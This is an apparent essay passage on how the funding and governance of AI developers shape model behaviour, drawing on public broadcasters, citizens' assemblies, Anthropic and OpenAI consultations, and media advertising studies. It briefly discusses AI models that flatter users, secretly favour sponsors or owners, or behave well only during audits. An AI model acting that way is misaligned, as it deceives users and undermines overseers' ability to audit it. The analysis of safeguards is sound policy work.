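Age matters more for reach. In 2023, 48 percent of Britons aged 16 to 24 watched any broadcast television in an average week, down from 76 percent in 2018, according to the media regulator, Ofcom. Some of those who don't watch use the BBC online, so the figure overstates how many the BBC has lost. In 2019, Anne Schulz, David Levy and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight European countries, including Britain, and found that the audience for public broadcasters' news tended to be older and better educated than the public as a whole. So a universal charge can make young people with little education pay for news that mostly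 reaches older people.

Broadcasters are trying to win back these viewers, and the way they measure success affects whom they serve. The BBC aims for people to use it for five hours a week, across five days and two platforms. In a comparison of ten broadcasters, also in Born and Lewis, Catherine Johnson and Dan Martin argue that such targets favour mass appeal over a wide range of programmes. An executive at the Danish broadcaster TV 2 told them that 10 percent of its content accounted for 80 percent of viewing on its streaming service, and that the broadcaster wanted fewer programmes with more impact. This is a sensible way to attract viewers, but it does little for people who prefer programmes in the other 90 percent.

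People can also misjudge how well a broadcaster serves them. In a 2022 study, 70 percent of participants who had called the BBC poor value changed their minds after nine days without it. Opinion surveys may therefore underestimate the value of services that people take for granted.

### Asking citizens to deliberate

A citizens' assembly gives people time to learn about a question and discuss it before they answer. In 2020 Lee Edwards and Giles Moss held one online for Ofcom about the future of public broadcasting. Over several sessions, 46 members of the public discussed the purpose of public broadcasting, and they then ranked what mattered to them. They gave high rankings to universal access, independence, varied content, trusted news and programmes that the market might not provide.

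They also wanted more transparency and a visible response to what the public said. Market research did not satisfy them, because people who do not take part never see it. They found it harder to agree on what the public good is. One participant asked, "in a diverse British population, who decides what is good for us?"

This assembly had no decision-making power, and people who agree to spend hours discussing broadcasting are probably more interested in it than most. Edwards and Moss say that deliberation helped participants think beyond their own preferences, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much the discussion changed their views. The study shows more clearly that ordinary people can handle the subject.

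The BBC's charter review has revived the idea. Edwards and Moss propose regular assemblies across the nations and regions of the UK, and want Ofcom to use the results when it evaluates the BBC. The British Academy (2026) also recommends assemblies, along with two independent expert bodies, one to recommend funding and one to oversee senior appointments. It says citizen representation deepens public support for broadcasters. The evidence comes mostly from comparing countries, and those that involve their citizens, such as Finland and Germany, also differ from the rest in many other ways.

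Governments sometimes act on what an assembly recommends. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister when the country held an assembly in 2024. About 450 people discussed fraudulent online advertisements in small groups by video, and parliament passed a law that summer requiring platforms to verify advertisers. The subject made agreement easier, since hardly anyone favours fraud. An assembly would find it much harder to agree on how an AI assistant should discuss abortion.

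### Anthropic's public constitution of 2023

AI developers have tried more limited forms of consultation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the experiment. The participants roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on them.

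Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. The researchers then favoured statements that had support in every group, using a score called group-aware consensus:

score = product over all groups of (A + 1) / (N + 2)

N is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement, and A is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme result.

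Suppose a group of 80 people and a group of 20 all vote on two statements. In the large group, 72 people agree with the first statement, as do 4 in the small one, for a total of 76. The second statement gets 56 and 14, for a total of 70. The first statement has more votes overall, but its consensus score is about 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the second, because most of the small group rejected it.

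The researchers removed duplicates and rewrote the chosen statements as instructions for training. They then tuned one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, disability and race. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to recast the question in a positive way than to refuse.

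This is good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public writes better rules than a company does, because the documents also differed in wording and emphasis, which could have caused the difference in bias. Both models were also much less capable than today's.

Anthropic kept the final decision and did not release the public model, though it later used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution written by its own staff. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an 84-page document written primarily for Claude. A long explanation of a company's reasoning is harder to assemble from short statements that people vote on, so the newer approach may leave less room for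 this kind of public contribution.

### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, larger attempt to connect participants' views to the company's model specification. It included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English.

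1. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people might disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choice.
2. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's specification.
3. Researchers looked for patterns where the two rankings differed and proposed changes to the specification. In a parallel procedure, a model proposed the changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
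4. OpenAI's internal review adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would reach 50 percent, which makes the agreement less impressive. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the specification's text. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

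OpenAI had some good reasons not to adopt every popular proposal. Someone who ranks four answers to one political request does not have to consider what happens if a campaign sends a million such requests. But the company did not explain these wider risks to participants and ask them again, or ask whether they accepted the final changes, as it could have done with a citizens' assembly.

Anthropic measured how public input changed a model that it did not release. OpenAI used public input to change the specification for its products, but did not report whether ChatGPT's answers moved closer to what participants wanted. The public could not reject either company's rules, whereas a German broadcasting council can refuse to elect a director general.

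OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that such feedback should "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but consultation alone cannot do that. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* similarly argues that Anthropic's constitution puts the company above operators and users and appears to settle questions that should remain open to democratic debate. American lawmakers could not simply write the rules instead because, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regulating the contents of these documents raises First Amendment problems.

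### How funding gives people different weights

A developer that never consults the public still gives some people's wishes more weight than others'. Advertising favors users with more to spend, subscriptions favor people willing to pay more, ratings favor the most frequent users, and elections favor citizens. The three-group market example showed which groups a developer would serve at all. Here we consider how much influence each group has over a choice that affects everyone, such as what to improve next.

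If a group has n people and each counts for v, its weight is

n × v ÷ (the sum of n × v over all groups)

The table applies this to an invented town of 100 adults. Each cell gives the value of one person, followed by the group's share of the total weight.

| Group | People | Advertising income per person | Would pay per month | Conversations per month | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
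| Professionals | 20 | $25 (50%) | $20 (40%) | 25 (25%) | 1 (24%) |
| Other employees | 40 | $8 (32%) | $12 (48%) | 20 (40%) | 1 (47%) |
| Pensioners | 25 | $6 (15%) | $3 (7.5%) | 4 (5%) | 1 (29%) |
| Foreign workers | 15 | $2 (3%) | $3 (4.5%) | 40 (30%) | 0 (0%) |

Suppose the developer can make only one improvement, either a simple voice service that the pensioners want or better answers in the foreign workers' languages. It would choose the voice service if advertising, subscriptions or elections determined its priorities. It would choose the languages only if it went by the number of conversations, because the foreign workers use the assistant ten times as often as the pensioners do. Under advertising, one professional has more weight than 12 foreign workers, but if the developer counts conversations, a professional has less weight than one foreign worker.

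Real funding is more complicated. A subscription with a single price of $12 would give no weight to people who would pay only $3. A developer that trains on users' ratings gives more weight to frequent users, who have more chances to rate responses, even if a government funds it. An elected government may also spend money on people who cannot vote, but it has less to lose by neglecting them.

People can pay for a public broadcaster without having a vote on its funding. In 2018, about 72 percent of Swiss voters chose to keep the country's broadcasting fee. Foreign residents, about a quarter of the population, also paid the fee but could not vote on it.

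The best argument for an assembly is that a random sample of residents would give every adult in the town the same chance of a say, including pensioners who rarely use the assistant and foreign workers who cannot vote. But equal weight is not always fair. People who depend on an assistant for medical information have more at stake than someone who tried it once, so an assembly would need to hear from them even if they were not selected.

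### When the majority is wrong

Equal votes can still let a majority treat a minority badly. If 90 of 100 people want an assistant to joke about a religion that the other 10 practise, counting the votes correctly will not protect the 10. A small assembly may not even hear their objection, because a group that makes up 1.5 percent of the population has about an even chance of having no member among 46 people chosen at random.

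Group-aware consensus gives minorities some protection, because a rule needs support from each group. However, Polis forms those groups from voting patterns, so a small minority that votes like everyone else on most subjects will not show up as a separate group. The majority can then still outvote that minority on the one subject it cares about most.

Requiring consensus can also let one group veto a rule that mainly protects another. In Anthropic's experiment, the statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities did not enter the public constitution because the groups disagreed about it. Some opponents may have wanted equal treatment for everyone, which is a reasonable position.

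Germany's councils instead reserve seats for particular groups, and the law requires all members to consider the whole public. A reserved seat lets a group raise objections, but one delegate among 60 cannot win a vote alone. Some protections therefore cannot be left to a vote, as with basic rights in a constitution. A public AI developer could let an assembly choose how formal the assistant's tone should be, but not whether it may insult disabled people. Somebody still has to decide which questions are protected, and a majority will usually have some influence over that too.

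### When one country pays and the world uses the model

When people around the world use a model that one country pays for, it is unclear which public should have a say. The Swiss residents who supported the Apertus charter had no mandate from users in Kenya or Brazil. If only the country that pays has a say, users elsewhere have to accept its values or find another model, but if all users have an equal say, the people who pay for the model may lose control of it.

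In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her main subject is how fast AI should advance, but such an assembly could also discuss how models should behave. If it chose 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 180 would come from India, 40 from the United States and 10 from Germany. If German households had paid for the model through a levy, they would probably object to having only about 1 percent of the seats, and their parliament could stop the funding. Participants from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to say what they think.

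One compromise would separate rules that affect everyone from rules that can vary. An international assembly could advise on matters such as requests for help with weapons, while each country's public could choose how the assistant discusses that country's history or addresses older people. OpenAI has said that future work could define several sets of defaults that reflect different values. Local defaults would make a model paid for by one country more acceptable elsewhere, but they need a limit, because a government allowed to choose how an assistant discusses the nation's history might leave out a massacre.

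## Safeguards for each kind of funding and the evidence that they work

Even good rules written for a model by a citizens' assembly will matter little if the model's funders can get around them. Newspapers, companies and public broadcasters have tried many ways to limit funders' influence, and some of these attempts produced enough evidence to judge what might work for AI.

### Walls between sales and content

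Newspapers traditionally keep a "wall" between the staff who sell advertising and the staff who write articles, to prevent direct pressure such as a sales manager asking an editor to drop a story. Gergely Nyilasy and Leonard Reid reported in 2011 that 70 to 90 percent of American newspaper editors had experienced pressure from advertisers, but that most said they did not give in. Editors might say this even if they had given in, so what they print is better evidence.

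Mutual funds pool many people's savings and invest them. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) tested whether a publication was more likely to mention a fund positively if the fund's company had advertised there over the previous year. They used recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines, and mentions in one column at each of two newspapers. They controlled for the fund's returns, costs, size and rating, and for the company's total advertising.

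| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Typical chance of a mention | Increase per $1 million of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 points |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| Money | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | | None found |
| New York Times | 1.1% | | None found |

By these estimates, 8 or 9 of the 100 funds on Money's annual list were advertisers' funds that would not have made it without advertising's influence. More than a fifth of the other two magazines' recommendations would also have been different without it. Yet editors at all three had publicly said that advertisers had no influence.

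The study can't completely rule out the alternative explanation that fund companies advertised where readers already liked their funds, but the result held up in several checks for this. The Journal's column was also a weaker test than the magazines, since it mostly reported news. Readers lost little, because the advertisers' funds later performed about as well as those they displaced. That would be less likely with medicines or loans, where the alternatives can differ a great deal.

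Carmakers that advertise in newspapers don't want their safety recalls publicized, even though readers need to know about them. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied how American newspapers covered these recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to their advertisers' recalls, especially the more serious ones. Competition between newspapers for readers reduced the bias, while competition from websites for advertising increased it. The separation between advertising and editorial decisions therefore seems to weaken when money is short, which is a concern for an AI developer that loses billions of dollars a quarter.

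### Building a wall into model training

Rules that separate advertising from an AI model have to cover the reward signal and the training data as well as where advertisements appear on the screen. Three rules would achieve most of this separation. The developer would remove conversations that carried advertisements, and any record of clicks, from its tuning data. The people who score answers would not know who advertises. Nobody would use advertising revenue to choose between two versions of the model.

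A company can keep such rules and still favour advertisers. Reuter found that Wine Spectator gave advertisers' wines slightly higher ratings, compared with the ratings of a magazine that took no advertising. Wine Spectator said that it tasted wines blind, but about half of the difference came from its selective retasting of advertisers' wines. An AI developer could do the same by repeating an evaluation only when the result was bad for an important customer. To prevent this, a rule on retesting would have to apply to every result, whoever it favoured.

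Influence can also enter through parts of the system outside the chat model. Qiu and Mei distinguish product mentions from three less visible kinds of influence: framing an answer, steering the user's next action, and shaping preferences over many conversations. A treadmill maker, for example, could gain from an answer that recommends buying a treadmill without naming a brand. An assistant that searches the web could favour sponsors when choosing which pages to read, and one that books travel could consult only one booking site, so the user never sees what the others offer. A wall that protects only the wording of answers would not prevent any of this.

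No outsider has tested a wall inside an AI developer. The magazine evidence suggests that a wall works better when no single industry supplies much of the revenue, though five publications are too few to establish a threshold.

### Holding a developer to its promise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and it does not have to prove intent. A false promise that advertising does not influence an assistant's answers would probably count as deceptive, because people may choose the assistant based on that promise.

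The closest precedent is LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products and called its information objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that companies could pay for higher rankings, and in 2020 LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle the case. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first broken promise of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order on privacy.

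A developer that sells rankings leaves contracts and invoices that investigators can find. If it instead tuned its model to talk more about products in general, there would be no sale to find, and the developer could argue that it had kept its promise because no advertiser had paid to change an answer. A more specific promise would be easier to enforce. If a developer said that it never used advertising data or revenue in training or in choosing between models, a single internal document could prove the statement false.

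The law offers fewer grounds for action against a developer that promises nothing. It can still punish undisclosed advertising, and European Union law specifically bans search services from hiding payments for a higher ranking. But a company that fears prosecution over a broad promise may replace it with a vague one.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Investors who want revenue soon may push a developer to cut testing or reward answers that keep users coming back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and a special share held by its founders could counter this pressure.

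The trust's main power is to elect most of the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and that the agreement governing the trust is not public. In early October 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three. Until the trust filled the vacancy, the other three directors could match the votes of the trust's three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

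The trust has used its power to choose directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. There is no public record of those directors blocking a product, a contract or a change to Claude. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A director with business experience might well stop a reckless decision, but might also see nothing wrong with advertising.

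The founders' share gives them just over half of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic prepared the extra votes to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their stock and can do so without losing those votes. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. The trust has no end date, but Anthropic can amend the trust's powers.

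These votes make it hard for shareholders to replace the leadership, but whoever controls the board, Anthropic still needs customers to cover the hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised to spend, mostly on computing. The share also increases the danger from owners themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the share concentrates authority in a small group whose judgments may shape Claude for years. Musk's control of Grok shows what can happen when an owner dislikes a model's answers and nobody can overrule him.

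### OpenAI's foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it appoints every director of the company that runs ChatGPT and can remove them at any time. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26 percent of the company, a stake that gives it money for charity but also a reason to want OpenAI's revenue to grow. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

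The foundation's predecessor used its greatest power once, in November 2023, when the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days and most of the board left. The episode shows that employees and an investor can force a board to reverse a decision it had the legal power to make, especially when the employees hold valuable stock. It does not prove that such a board must lose, because the directors had explained their decision poorly.

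There has been no public sign that the foundation has removed a director since the restructuring. ChatGPT began showing ads about three months after the restructuring, and the foundation evidently did not stop it.

### Do such structures work?

Research on Danish companies gives some support to foundation ownership. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that companies owned by foundations, such as Carlsberg, tended to borrow less, change their managers less often and survive longer than others. This suggests that foundation ownership encourages patience, though founders of stable companies may be more likely to set up foundations. The findings offer little evidence on whether these companies are more honest with customers.

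Safeguards against an owner have a worse record. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times of London in 1981, he promised the government that its editors would be independent and that he would not dismiss one without the approval of independent directors. A year later the editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure, which did not require the directors' approval.

A trust or foundation would be more useful in overseeing model training if changes to the specification required its approval and it could see the reward signal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly described such powers. Staff would also need a way to report an owner's request directly to the trustees, because trustees otherwise learn about training from the managers they supervise.

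A more direct safeguard against flattery is a test that a model must pass before release. After withdrawing its sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch. Such a test addresses the exact failure that occurred and costs little to run. But the managers who want the launch can change the pass mark, so a committee that does not answer to them should control the test. There is no outside evidence yet on how well OpenAI's version works.

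### Protecting public money from ministers

Long funding settlements address the threat to withdraw money. For *Better protecting BBC financial independence*, Moore (2016) interviewed ten people who knew the BBC's funding negotiations or similar processes elsewhere. One weakness they identified was that settlements had no set length and had lasted from one to seven years. They suggested a fixed cycle like the five-year one for Britain's railway network, a requirement to justify each settlement publicly, and an independent body to examine it. These were ideas for discussion, and Moore did not test their effects.

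Britain later adopted a more regular cycle, but a government can evade one unless the settlement specifies the exact formula as well as the number of years. In 2022 ministers promised that the licence fee would rise with inflation from April 2024. The usual measure, an average over twelve months, would have raised the fee by 9 percent to about £173. In December 2023 the government instead used the rate for a single month, 6.7 percent, and set the fee at £169.50. The BBC said this left it about £90 million short.

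A public AI developer would need guaranteed funding for at least one complete training cycle, from collecting data to releasing the model. The government could pay the money into a separate account before training began, so that a minister could not stop a half-finished run because the model gave an awkward answer. Legislators could still cancel the money, as the US Congress did with public broadcasting, but they would have to do it openly.

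Staggered appointments are meant to stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once. Suppose a board has nine members with six-year terms, and three seats become vacant every two years. A government that filled every vacancy would need two rounds to appoint a majority, which would take between two and four years. If it filled only one seat in each round, and parliament and the universities filled the other two, its appointees would never hold more than three seats. A small team controls a model's reward signal, so the head of that team may need the same protection from dismissal as the board.

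Such rules are common advice. *The Freedom and Independence of Public Service Media in Europe* (Psychogiopoulou, Anagnostou and colleagues, 2017) compared European standards with practice in 14 countries. The standards call for managers' terms that do not follow the electoral calendar, no dismissals over editorial disagreements, and adequate long-term funding. Countries had adopted them very unevenly. Psychogiopoulou and colleagues concluded that the standards can support independence but can't guarantee it. Moore's interviewees likewise thought that the strength of safeguards depends on the people responsible for them.

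Requiring governments to give public reasons for funding decisions has better evidence behind it, at least in Germany, where the Constitutional Court overruled a state that blocked a funding increase without giving a valid reason. The requirement works because a court can enforce it. Without a court, a minister can usually find a respectable reason, such as the state of the public finances. The requirement also doesn't prevent deals that both sides prefer to keep private, so a public AI developer could publish every request that a minister or official makes about its model, with exceptions for security.

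### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Union turned some of these standards into binding law. Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, in force since 8 August 2025, requires every member state to guarantee that its public media are independent and offer a range of opinions. It has three main parts:

- Governments must appoint the heads of public media through open procedures, with criteria set in advance and terms long enough for real independence. They may dismiss a head early only in exceptional cases, with reasons that a court can review.
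- Funding must follow transparent criteria set in advance and be adequate, sustainable and predictable.
- An independent body must monitor all this and publish its findings.

The article does not specify who should make appointments or which kind of funding to use, so a licence fee and a tax-funded grant can both comply.

The European Commission enforces the law by sending a country a formal letter, then a detailed opinion, and finally taking it to the EU's Court of Justice. This process often takes years. In December 2025 the Commission opened a case against Hungary that covered public media among other subjects. Hungarian voters replaced the government four months later, so no one will learn from the case whether legal pressure could have changed the old government's behaviour. Italy had still not complied by the summer of 2026 and received warnings.

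Low-risk countries also need watching. In December 2025, Lithuania's governing parties tried to make it easier to dismiss the head of the public broadcaster, LRT. Thousands protested in Vilnius, and parliament slowed the bill. Critics could cite the new European law, but the protests and the opposition probably mattered more.

In sixteen months, Article 5 has produced only letters, warnings and arguments. It also probably would not protect a public AI developer, because the act covers services whose main purpose is to provide programmes or publications under someone's editorial responsibility, and nobody edits an assistant's individual answers. A country that wanted similar protection for a public model would need a separate law.

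### Publishing the aims of training

Publishing its training aims makes it harder for a developer to change them quietly to suit a payer. Specifications already do part of this by describing how the model should behave, but they usually leave out what the reward signal measures. A fuller statement would list each component of the reward signal, such as users' ratings or time spent in the app, with its approximate weight. It would also identify which conversations the developer uses and who can change the reward components.

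The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring this. Developers of general-purpose models must record how they trained each model and what it is designed to optimise for, and give that record to the EU's AI Office if it asks. They have to publish only a summary of the training data.

Publishing a model's instructions or a developer's aims may reveal little on its own. xAI was already publishing Grok's instructions when users noticed its bias towards Musk, and nothing in the instructions explained the bias. A developer can also publish an aim so general, such as "helpfulness", that almost any reward signal fits it. Publication is useful mainly because it gives an auditor a definite claim to check.

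### Comparing answers before and after a change of funding

An outside audit could help detect a payer's influence, which is invisible in any single answer. The auditor would ask a model the same questions before and after a new payer arrives. Some questions would concern the payer's interests. Similar questions unrelated to those interests would show how much the answers had changed for reasons other than the new funding. The auditor would need notice of the change in funding and access to the product that the public uses. The developer should also keep a working copy of the old model so that the auditor can add questions later.

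Such comparisons can find a bias that ordinary checks miss, as the Mount Sinai experiment with drug advertisements showed.

A developer could evade the audit by changing the model gradually. Suppose the original model recommends a sponsor in 20 percent of answers, and each of eight new versions adds one percentage point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a single step, the auditor would need about 25,600 answers from each version. To have the same chance of detecting the difference between the original and the eighth version, the auditor would need only about 440 answers from each. Audits should therefore always compare a new version with the original as well as with the previous version.

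Another way to cheat is to behave well only during tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI auditor would similarly have to use ordinary accounts and keep its test questions secret.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. This is unusually strong evidence that an audit works better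 if the company doesn't choose or pay the auditor. The experiment tested pollution audits, but an AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest.

### The auditors that six American companies will hire

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Under the accord, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of directors that receives the reports.

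In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will also have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

The auditors' task is to assess whether the companies' controls work. Those controls cover risks from a model's capabilities and "alignment", including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Mascellino's account mentions neither advertising nor political pressure. Alignment could in principle cover whether a model secretly favours a sponsor over its user, and a company could tell its auditor to check for this. But an auditor who checks only existing controls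 will miss commercial influence if the company has no control for it.

Political influence is even less likely to come up. Officials from the government's AI task force agreed on the deadlines with the companies, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. An auditor working under this accord would be in an awkward position if the pressure on a model came from the government.

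The accord could still be useful because it gets outside auditors into the companies, and expanding their task later should be easier than starting from nothing. To cover payers' influence, the auditors would have to examine the reward signal, the use of advertising data and any requests from owners or officials. Someone other than the company should choose the auditor.

### Several independent payers

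A developer with many payers can withstand losing one. It can easily ignore a threat to leave from a payer that supplies 1 percent of its revenue, but refusing one that supplies 28 percent could mean laying off staff. The mutual fund study fits this pattern, since the bias appeared only at publications that depended heavily on fund companies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits too, since the contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue.

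A rule could cap the share of a developer's income from any one payer, or require the developer to disclose every payer that provides more than, say, 5 percent. The evidence does not support a particular number. The payers also have to be independent of each other, because ten car manufacturers that all dislike coverage of recalls amount to one payer on that subject. A government can get around a cap by acting through state-owned companies, and an investor can by supplying cheap computing instead of money. Having many payers also doesn't help people who cannot pay, since all the payers may prefer to ignore them.

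### The best-supported safeguard for each kind of funding

The table rates the evidence for each safeguard in the settings where it has been tried, mostly outside AI. A developer's owner can have influence under all four kinds of funding.

| Funding | Main risk | Best-supported safeguard | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Answers that quietly favour advertisers or create openings for them | No dependence on one industry, with outside comparisons of answers to check the wall | Moderate for newspapers and magazines, none yet for assistants in use |
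| Subscription | Flattery, and neglect of people who pay little | Tests for sycophancy that sales managers cannot overrule, though these do nothing for people who pay little | Weak: one well-documented failure, and no trial of the remedy |
| Government money | Control through appointments and budgets | Legal protection of appointments and dismissals, divided among several bodies | Moderate for broadcasters, though good laws and good political habits tend to occur together |
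| Levy | Politicians who delay or bargain over the rate | An independent commission, with reasons for any departure that a court can enforce | Moderate, but almost entirely from Germany |
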